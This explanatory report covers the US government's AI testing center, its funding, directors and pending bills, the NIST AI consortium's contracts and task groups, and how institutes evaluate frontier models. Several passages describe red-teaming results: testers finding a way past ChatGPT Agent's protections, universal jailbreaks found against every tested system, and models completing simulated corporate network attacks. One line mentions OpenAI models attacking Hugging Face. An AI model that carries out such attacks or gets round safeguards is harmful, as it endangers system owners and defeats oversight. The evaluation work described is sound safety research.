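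According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the center part of an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and put it in charge of assessments related to national security. The plan also told regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The center has no powers of its own, but a regulator that adopted its tests could act on the results. The plan does not commit any regulator to using them. It had a clearer effect on developers, and by May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements with the center to fit the plan's priorities.

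The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed almost nothing except the vocabulary. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October, in a report CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The current mission statement closely follows the June 2025 version, which SSTI, a science and technology policy non-profit, reproduced in part at the time. The main difference is that "SI", for super intelligence, has replaced "AI". The new text also refers to "NIST staff" where the old one named the agency's Information Technology Laboratory.

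### Ten million dollars and an acting director

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Roll Call describes the 2026 sum as "up to" $10 million. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) also gave an annual figure of $10 million in November. The center's work had grown in the meantime, and by May 2026 the center had agreements with five major developers.

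Few people defend the center's budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said the people it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted to bring them into government for limited tours of duty. Representative Jay Obernolte said the right figure was probably closer to $100 million a year. That week, OpenAI had disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, and Obernolte said the incident showed how urgent the center's work was.

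OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which is unusual for a company whose products the center tests. OpenAI may want competent tests, but it may also prefer stronger voluntary testing to regulation.

The center has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became director in April 2026. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to take the job, but held it for only four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of AI. The Associated Press wrote that officials fired him, while MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Post, reports that they asked him to resign.

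Chris Fall, a science administrator who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, succeeded Burns. He resigned in July, after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* However, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an official indicated everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim.

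Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director as well. In July he was reportedly assessing candidates for the permanent post. In November the Associated Press found that nobody had yet filled it.

The removal of Burns shows a staffing problem that more money would not solve. Much of the expertise in frontier models is inside the companies that build them, so a good candidate is likely to have worked for one. Such a person may be too lenient with a former employer or too hard on its rivals, and a government may reasonably ask for safeguards, but Burns had already given up his equity. If a past job at an out-of-favour company disqualifies candidates, the center will have fewer people to choose from, and developers may wonder whether politics also affects its tests.

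### An institute without a statute

The center exists because the executive branch chose to create it. Congress funds it, but it "lacks a formal authorization from Congress", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Section 22A gives NIST a legal basis for working on AI but does not require the agency to have a separate center for testing frontier models.

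Because no statute establishes the center, a Commerce Secretary could change its name and aims by announcement, without asking Congress. Officials could remove its director within days, leave the post open for months, and ask its staff to report informally to the White House. A later secretary could probably fold the center into another part of NIST. The lack of a statute also makes it harder to recruit people or plan research over several years, because nobody can promise that the center will keep its purpose after the next election.

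Still, the center has survived a change of president and the revocation of the order that prompted it. MeriTalk traces the effort to write the center into law to a bipartisan House task force on AI that Obernolte co-led in the previous Congress. Support from both parties has protected the center to some extent, but not its mandate or its directors.

### The bills to supply one

The bill that has advanced furthest is Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. He introduced it on 18 June 2026, and it has five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

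The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, giving the institute its fourth name. The center would sign voluntary agreements with developers, as the institute does now, but it could run classified evaluations as well as unclassified ones. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The Secretary would have to report to Congress each year on the center's budget and goals.

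The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice the present budget. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. The bill would also let the center hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's.

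It would give the center no power over developers, expressly denying its director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The center would need a company's consent to publish information the company hands over, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

Developers would then have less reason to hide a model's faults from the center. But if the center learned from a developer's records that a model was dangerous, a regulator could not use those records against the developer and would have to find other evidence. The British institute, by contrast, may share its findings with regulators where appropriate.

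The bill would not make the center fully secure, either. The director would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so a secretary could again remove a director within days. The center would still not have to publish its evaluations. The section would expire five years after enactment, and before then the Secretary could study whether to move the center out of NIST or make it a separate agency within the department.

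Another bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, would keep the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced it in April 2026. Its text, on the legislative site Bill Sponsor, includes the "safety of artificial intelligence systems" in the center's purpose, although Lutnick had removed "safety" from the center's name.

A broader bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would take the center beyond measuring and advising. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would require large developers to hire private auditors certified by the center, called "independent verification organizations", to check their safety frameworks. The auditors would report to the center, which would gain authority over them but still have none over the models.

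Legislators who want stronger powers over models have mostly turned to agencies other than NIST, as Gottheimer did with the National Security Agency. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off its most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By contrast, two representatives proposed in October that NIST develop voluntary standards for protecting models from foreign exploitation, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports.

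None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026. In September, according to Saxena, Obernolte hoped to combine the parts of his package for a vote in December. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), published in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on 24 November, reported that Republicans still wanted to pass the legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. It gives the center's proposed budget as $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, which is the figure in a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June and five times what the committee approved.

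Any bill that has not passed by 3 January lapses, and Democrats will then control both chambers. The center has support in both parties, so its sponsors could introduce a new bill with some confidence. The harder dispute is over how far federal law should override state AI laws. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan might advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her new version, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

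## What members of the NIST AI consortium sign, do and produce

The US institute has never had enough money to hire all the specialists it needs, and NIST planned from the start to borrow some. The day after the government announced the institute in November 2023, NIST (2023) invited outside organizations to join a consortium, calling it a "core element" of the new body. In the formal notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST said it would use members' resources to carry out the tasks in President Biden's executive order.

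Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, the usual contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside organization. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, both parties to a CRADA can contribute staff, equipment and facilities. The outside partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay its partner, so consortium members do their share of the work at their own expense.

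A member signing the contract might be a university laboratory that studies how to measure what chatbots know about dangerous chemistry. It wants to compare its methods with other people's, and it has no model of its own.

### From a letter to a contract

The laboratory first sends NIST a letter of interest. The letter must describe the role the laboratory would play, the expertise it would bring, and any data, products or services it would use. It should not contain trade secrets, because NIST does not treat anything in these letters as proprietary.

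NIST took letters for 75 days, until 15 January 2024, and received more than 600, according to the consortium's first web page at NIST. By 8 February, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium, it had more than 200 members, and later more than 280. NIST's rule was to choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. The notice set no quotas for universities, companies or civil society, so the mix of members depended largely on who applied and how quickly.

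Each member has to offer something useful. The notice listed 17 fields of expertise, including red-teaming, fairness, economic analysis and psychometrics (the science of measuring abilities through tests). A small laboratory could offer a specialist in one field, while a large company could also offer a model, computing infrastructure or a hall for workshops.

If NIST accepts the laboratory, the university receives the contract. Its lawyers have little to negotiate, since NIST told potential members at an early workshop that "everyone signs the same one". The agency put a template online in December 2023. It set an annual fee of $1,000, which is small compared with the salary of a researcher who spends a day a week on the consortium's work.

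According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST screens each organization before offering it a contract, and individuals cannot join on their own. The contract must name everyone who takes part, including people who help only briefly and never deal with NIST. A doctoral student who joins a university laboratory after the contract is signed cannot work on the project until NIST returns a signed amendment. Someone who can legally bind the university must sign the contract, and the lead researcher may not have that authority.

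NIST encourages foreign organizations to apply. It can offer a different agreement to organizations that cannot legally sign a CRADA.

### Inside a working group

Under the 2023 template, members do their work in working groups, steering committees help direct it, and NIST makes the final decisions. The five original groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. When NIST launched the consortium, it named the same subjects as areas in which members would help develop guidelines. Our imagined laboratory would probably join the capability evaluations group.

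Suppose a consortium member has written 200 chemistry questions, and a company in the group lets it test a model with them. Another member puts the same questions to the same model and gets a much higher score, perhaps because it gave the model several attempts at each question or accepted incomplete answers. Neither score is much use to a government that wants to know how dangerous the model is. The group would try to find out why the scores differ and agree on a procedure that other testers can repeat. NIST calls this kind of work measurement science. The founding notice allowed for such trials by including the evaluation of "test systems and prototypes" to inform later work on measurement.

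The members may disagree about the procedure. A company might object to questions that make its model look dangerous, and the laboratory might overrate questions it wrote itself. Because NIST makes the final decision, the companies cannot win the dispute just by outnumbering the laboratory. But NIST can also overrule a sound technical judgement, and it answers to a Commerce Secretary who has already rewritten the institute's aims once.

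The company will also want to keep some information secret. The template has rules on proprietary information, and section 3710a adds legal protection. The government may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information from a partner. For up to five years, it may also protect research results that would have been confidential if they had come from the partner. A company can therefore show NIST how its model behaves with less fear that the details will become public. It still has a reason to withhold information from a working group, because its competitors may be members too.

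Members of the AI consortium agree to dedicate inventions to the public domain, whereas the partner in an ordinary CRADA has an option on an exclusive licence for what the government's researchers invent in the joint work. If the laboratory and its partners invent a better way to test AI models' knowledge of chemistry, for example, no member can patent it, and testers outside the consortium can use it free of charge. A firm that sells evaluations might therefore keep its best methods out of the consortium.

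The template requires a 30-day review before members jointly publish a result. That is short by the standards of academic publishing, but it gives participants time to find mistakes and confidential details. A company can also use the review to press for gentler wording, though the laboratory can object.

A member can leave on 30 days' notice. This suits a university whose grant has run out, but NIST cannot count on having a particular company's model for the whole of a long project.

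### Tests that the contract leaves out

Article 4.6 of the template excluded tests of specific models for national-security capabilities from the consortium's purpose. NIST and a developer have to arrange such tests in a separate agreement.

The laboratory can therefore help the consortium develop a test of chemical knowledge, and the institute can later use it on an unreleased model. But the laboratory will have no part in that evaluation and may never learn the result.

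Membership in the consortium does not give members a role in the government's national-security evaluations, and a developer's membership does not show that the government has tested its models. Many people have assumed otherwise. In the full headline of *White House touts new AI safety consortium*, VentureBeat wrote that more than 200 leading firms were "to test and evaluate models". NIST encouraged the idea by calling the consortium the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet established. That description was fair, since many members do test AI systems in their own work.

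Members could still use a model to try out a method, as in the chemistry example, and article 4.6 did not rule out work on whether a system is reliable or fair. It did exclude the tests that governments worry about most, which are also the ones people usually mean when they talk about assessing frontier models.

Keeping these tests out of a group of 280 organizations makes practical sense. If an evaluation finds a working route to a chemical weapon, few people should see the result. The tests also expose weaknesses in unreleased products, and a developer would probably refuse to hand over a model if its competitors in the consortium could see them.

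NIST has kept to this division of labour since. When the institute needed companies to host and run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, NIST advertised on the federal contracting site SAM.gov, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*.

### The relaunch of 2026

The consortium lost much of its original purpose in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The contracts could continue because the law on CRADAs gave them a separate legal basis, but little was heard of the consortium afterwards. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the relaunch, on 29 May 2026, as the first news of it in some time.

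According to NIST (2026), the consortium's new legal and political basis is the 2020 act on AI, Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan. The plan recommended using the consortium to develop a measurement science that would promote AI. NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and called for new members. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, two and a half years after the first work began.

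NIST also gave the consortium a commercial purpose. The agency wants it to help build an "AI evaluation ecosystem", invest in science that uses AI, and promote American AI technology. The goal of promoting American technology gives members the same reason NIST has to hesitate over results that would embarrass an American company.

Six task groups replaced the five working groups. The table pairs each original subject with the closest new work. It also draws on PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), which lists focus areas, broader subjects around which NIST may organize activities.

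| Subject of an original group | Closest work in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods; draft standards for testing | Kept, with a more general purpose |
| Risk management for generative AI | Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | Narrowed to tools for assessing risks and impacts |
| Red-teaming | Part of BENGAL, which studies how open language models are to attack | No group of its own |
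| Synthetic content | Authentication of digital content, as a focus area | No group of its own |
| Safety and security | Cybersecurity and high-security data centres, as focus areas | No group of its own |

NIST is restarting the earlier consortium's Chemical and Biological Security Task Group. The AI Documentation Cards group has no obvious predecessor among the original five groups. It will write standard templates for describing datasets, models, whole systems and the tests run on them, so that buyers can compare products without first working out how each company presents its information.

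The group on draft standards has the clearest route to influence. It will write "zero drafts", preliminary standards as complete as its members can make them, and submit them to the private organizations that run the formal standards process. Those organizations can revise or reject the drafts. A finished standard, like NIST's own guidance, isn't binding until a regulator or buyer adopts it.

Two groups work for particular government programmes. Annotation for AI Risks and Validity will develop a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) will work with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. BENGAL looks for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models. It aims to let intelligence analysts use these models with confidence,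 so it focuses mainly on whether a model will fail its user, while a safety institute also has to assess how a model that works perfectly could help an attacker.

Chemistry and biology are the only dangerous capabilities with their own task group, and NIST describes its task only as sharing insights on measurement and evaluation. No group is devoted to models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks, although this was the danger governments were most concerned about in 2026. No group deals specifically with models that deceive their operators or escape control, a risk NIST had not named in the 2023 notice either.

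The expertise that NIST asks for has shifted in the same way. By October 2026, NIST had shortened its list of fields from 17 to 11. It had removed AI safety, red-teaming, fairness, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, socio-technical methods and the study of how people work with AI, and had added security vulnerabilities. Most of the remaining fields were the same as in 2023, except that "super intelligence" had replaced "AI", as in "Super Intelligence Metrology".

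### What the amendment changed

The amended contract limits what members can tell the public about the consortium. A member may use one fixed statement, which begins with the member's name, describes the consortium's aim and cites the two official notices. NIST tells members that "any further public statements should not be made" and threatens "appropriate action" against those who make them. Members may repost announcements on social media if NIST was the original source. Members who want to publish an opinion article must send the draft to NIST, where staff and the public affairs office review and clear it.

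In 2024, NIST published a page of statements that consortium members had written. Adobe, for instance, said it was honoured to join and gave its views on trust and the value of standards.

The limits have a reasonable purpose, since a company could use its membership to suggest that the government had tested or approved its product. According to the fixed statement, NIST does neither. But NIST could have prevented this by just banning claims of endorsement. The actual rule also limits what a member can say if it thinks that a task group is wasting time or that a company has too much influence over the group. Because the rule covers statements about the consortium, it need not stop our laboratory from publishing its chemistry results, but the laboratory would have to be much more careful about describing how the group reached them.

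It is less clear whether the fee and article 4.6 still apply. NIST published the 2023 template online, but in 2026 it sent draft amendments to existing members and promised a template to qualifying applicants.

PolicyRisk's summary of the May notice describes joining as free, which would mean that NIST had dropped the $1,000 fee. This is weak evidence, because the site gives similar assurances about cost in its summaries of unrelated notices. NIST mentions no fee in its new FAQs or its call for letters, but it didn't mention one in the 2023 notice either, and the template published a month later included the fee.

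There is better evidence that something like article 4.6 remains. The fixed statement includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium." This is broader than the old article in one respect, because it covers all evaluations of commercial products, not only those for national-security capabilities.

The May notice still allows some national-security work. According to PolicyRisk, NIST may set up separate research groups for it and alone decides who takes part. Participants would have to meet extra security requirements, and NIST would set the rules for classified work after the relaunch. This most likely means that members could study methods for national-security tests in these groups, but that tests of a developer's product would take place outside them. The laboratory with the chemistry questions would be a natural candidate for such a group if it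 passed the security checks.

### What the consortium has produced

NIST gave the consortium nine broad tasks in 2023, including developing guidelines and best practices, benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, test environments, red-teaming guidance, and tools for authenticating digital content. After two and a half years, readers should be able to compare these tasks with a list of finished work.

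FedScoop found in May 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it was unclear what the consortium had been doing. In an announcement that week, NIST credited the consortium with "laying a foundation for global AI metrology" but did not name any guideline, benchmark or tool that members had completed.

In July 2024 NIST released the *Generative AI Profile*, a companion to its risk framework, and draft guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. In November it released a report on synthetic content. These subjects match those of the consortium's working groups closely enough that members may well have contributed.

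It is much harder to tell what the members contributed. NIST also relied on public comments and, for the *Generative AI Profile*, on a separate public working group set up before the consortium. According to the workshop slides, NIST modelled the consortium on its experience with that group. The three documents are reasonable candidates for a list of the consortium's results, but a shared subject does not show who did the work.

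The new arrangements may make some results easier to trace. Both a zero draft on testing and a set of documentation cards would come from a task group with a public name and purpose. Outsiders could then compare the draft with the eventual standard.

Some secrecy is justified. If a group published its best questions about biological weapons, developers could train models on them, which would make the scores meaningless. The questions might also help someone who wanted such a weapon. Neither reason applies to meeting dates, the names of attending organizations or a list of completed documents.

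In its 2023 notice, NIST said that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The same promise appears in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) and on its main page for the renamed consortium. By October 2026, NIST had removed those words from the matching sentence in its call for letters of interest. In the call, NIST says members will receive the complete list of activities, with goals and outcomes, but it does not offer the list to the public.

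In December 2023, before the consortium began its work, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST and "chastised the agency for a lack of transparency", according to a Politico report relayed by VentureBeat.

### Who belongs, and whose interests they bring

The membership is varied, but companies are prominent in it. Fifteen names from the beginning of NIST's alphabetical list give a rough idea:

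| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies that mainly sell technology or consulting | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Ardent Management Consulting, Autodesk |
| Other companies | Beck's Superior Hybrids (seeds), Beckman Coulter (laboratory equipment), Boeing |
| Trade associations | Bank Policy Institute, BSA (software) |
| AI evaluators | Apollo Research |
| Non-profits | Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, Black in AI |
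| Universities and medical schools | Baylor College of Medicine |

Eleven of the fifteen are companies or associations that represent them, not counting Apollo Research. That proportion may not hold for all 280 members. An alphabetical list puts the many American universities whose names begin with "University" near the end, and the fifteen include none of the consortium's state and local governments.

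A company that helps design the tests for its own products through a consortium can shape them to its advantage without bribing or deceiving anyone. It can send more staff to meetings than a university can, volunteer to write the first draft, and argue for measurements on which its models do well. It also owns the models that others need for their experiments. Members work at their own expense, so the organizations with the most money can do the most work.

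The draft standards give companies a second opportunity for influence. A company can help write a zero draft in the consortium and then join the standards organization that revises it. A few firms that can afford to take part for several years might shape much of the final text, even if everyone follows the rules.

The contract contains some safeguards. Under the 2023 template, all members sign the same terms and owe the same small fee, so a company cannot buy a better position by contributing more cash. No member can own the inventions. Article 4.6 excluded members from the government's most sensitive tests, so a company on a working group did not help judge its own unreleased model or a competitor's. NIST's final say is the most important safeguard, because it allows the agency to reject a measurement that suits the industry and misleads everyone else.

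These rules do more to stop a company from taking possession of the results than from choosing what gets studied. Companies may shape the work by deciding what to volunteer for, and nothing in the contract prevents that. If the companies in a group offered their models only for work on documentation, for example, NIST could decide that testing for cyber capabilities matters more, but it could not force anyone to supply a model or a specialist.

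NIST may also hesitate to overrule companies whose competitiveness it is supposed to promote. A company that wants easier tests can argue that hard ones would hurt American products abroad.

Still, companies in the consortium have different interests. A seed company or an aircraft maker may buy far more AI than it sells, and buyers want tests that reveal bad products. Banks have their own regulators and good reason to check that a model is reliable before using it. Rival developers can also check each other, since each would object to a benchmark that favored the other. Developers are least likely to disagree about a measurement that would make all of them look bad, and such measurements would come up in a group on dangerous capabilities.

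The companies employ many of the people who know how frontier models behave, so a test written without them might be easy to defeat or might measure the wrong thing. Letting outsiders see who proposed what is a better remedy for the companies' influence than excluding them. If NIST published attendance lists, drafts and its reasons for rejecting members' suggestions, a critic could check whether the final text had moved towards the companies' position. NIST could publish these without revealing dangerous test questions or trade secrets.

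The current rules make that check difficult. NIST has published little about the consortium's work, and the members who have seen it are allowed to say almost nothing in public beyond the fixed statement. Our laboratory could object inside its group, ask NIST to overrule the companies, or leave on 30 days' notice. To explain its objection in a newspaper while still a member, it would first have to send the article to NIST for clearance.

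## How governments test frontier models and what they have found

The tests that NIST keeps out of its consortium take place under separate agreements, each between one institute and one developer. The US institute signed its first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to work with the British institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

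These agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as "non-legally binding", so a company could go back on its promise to send models without breaking the law.

In May 2026 the US institute reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that, according to NIST, cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, giving feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts from several agencies that the institute convenes. The institute needs their help because other agencies hold much of the government's knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* lists the Departments of Defense, Energy and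 Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies among the institute's partners on evaluations. The agreements also support tests in classified environments, for which Executive Order 14409 has since created a separate framework.

The British institute's agreements are voluntary too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists joint red-teaming of the company's safeguards against biological misuse among its work with the two institutes.

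The public knows little about the agreements' exact terms. In its two announcements, NIST did not state how long before a release the institute must receive a model, how long it may test, or whether a developer can object to publication. So outsiders can't tell whether a company that hands over a model two days before launch is keeping its agreement. The May announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, people familiar with the matter said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order.

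### Which version of a model the testers get

The US institute CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) distinguishes model-level safeguards, such as trained refusals, from system-level ones, such as classifiers that run outside the model. CAISI measured the capabilities of American models using versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would interfere less, and tested how well the safeguards worked using the public configuration. It did not remove the models' trained refusals, so its capability scores may still be too low for a model that declined part of the work.

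Testers sometimes need access to the whole product. In July 2025 the US institute looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The institute got early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. OpenAI reports that the testers found two new vulnerabilities and at first thought nobody could exploit them, but later found a way past the product's protections that worked about half the time.

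Since then, the British institute has received more public credit for such discoveries than its American counterpart. Developers describe a model's tests in a document called a model card or system card. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This is only a rough measure of the two institutes' work, because the companies decide what to put in the cards.

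### From a risk to a result

An institute first has to turn a general worry into something it can measure. The worry that a model might help with chemical weapons could be about a novice who asks a chatbot for advice or an expert who wants to save time. In either case, testers would want to measure uplift, which is how much better the person does with the model than without it. For cyber-attacks, they might instead test what the model can do alone. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

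Evaluators next write the tasks, the simplest of which are questions with known answers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the US institute developed with Scale AI and released in October 2026. Experts chose questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got roughly 67% right. Models often answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use.

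Scale and the institute keep the questions secret from developers so that no model can learn the answers in training. But the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are good.

The institutes also test cyber capabilities with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a computer system and retrieve hidden text. A program can score the result by checking that text. These challenges test one skill at a time. A cyber range, a simulated network on which the model must carry out a whole attack, is more realistic but takes much longer to build and run.

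The testers then decide what tools to give the model and how much work it may do, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Small choices can affect the scores. When the US institute tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from the developer that fixed the format of the answer. Without that prompt, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. When it tests open-weight models, the institute also repeats a benchmark that the developer has already reported. If it can't get a similar score, it may have set the model up badly.

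A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers repeat the tasks and estimate how uncertain the average is. NIST's February 2026 guidance on this distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Accuracy on all similar questions is usually more useful, because real attackers aren't limited to the questions in a test, but the estimate is also more uncertain. The British institute, AISI, has released optstop, a tool that it says continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are good enough.

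Finally, the institute reports what it found to the developer and to other parts of government, and sometimes to the public.

### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes first tested models together in late 2024, only months after the first US agreements. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release.

Their findings about what models can do are now mainly of historical interest. No model could complete the British institute's expert-level cyber challenges before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Even a correct, reassuring result from 2024 could therefore have been a poor guide to the models that companies were selling 18 months later.

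The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from less than 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Safeguards had also improved. Over several generations of models, the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. But they still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

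### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In April 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network it also used to test GPT-5.5. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the exercise did not measure whether it would break in without being told to.

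Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Both models and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. Some older models had fewer attempts at that budget, and Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o were run only up to 10 million tokens. This makes the comparison with those two less fair, because models kept making progress as their budgets grew.

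AISI also noted that the network had no active defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and that there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers in the network.

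In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The new version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

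### What ten attempts can establish

With only ten attempts, luck could explain much of an increase from 3 successes to 6, so the increase doesn't show that the model's ability has doubled.

Suppose that a model has the same chance p of completing the attack on every attempt and that the attempts are independent. If it succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the exact 95% interval for p runs from about 7% to about 65%. If p were below that range, the model would have less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding 3 or more times. If p were above it, the model would have less than a 2.5% chance of succeeding 3 or fewer times. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is 26% to 88%.

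| Model on The Last Ones | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | AISI |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Help Net Security |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Help Net Security |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 26% to 65%, so both could have the same true success rate. A direct comparison is better, because overlap alone does not settle whether the rates differ. Together, the two versions succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If we divided those 9 successes at random between two groups of ten attempts, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time, so the observed gap is weak evidence of an improvement.

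If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need roughly 40 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The institute later reported a median cost of $168 for one model's successful runs on a harder range. At that price, the computing for 40 runs would cost less than $7,000, but each run can take many hours, and experts have to review what the model did.

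The improvement is probably real, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one had failed to complete. For some decisions, the exact success rate matters little. One complete attack shows that a model can carry one out, and an attacker who can try ten times may need only one success.

The British institute also tracks progress on many shorter tasks, measuring each by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute said it could not tell whether this was a new, faster trend. Its tests were also becoming too easy to distinguish the best models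 from one another.

Sceptics question how well these scores predict real-world harm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is a fair warning against predicting disaster from benchmark scores. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, which may explain the lack of catastrophe as much as any limits on the model's abilities.

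### A network with no planted weakness

The Last Ones contains a route that its designers planted for the model to find. The British institute wanted its next ranges to have better defences. It built the hardest, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the design. Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research, and it has no planted route.

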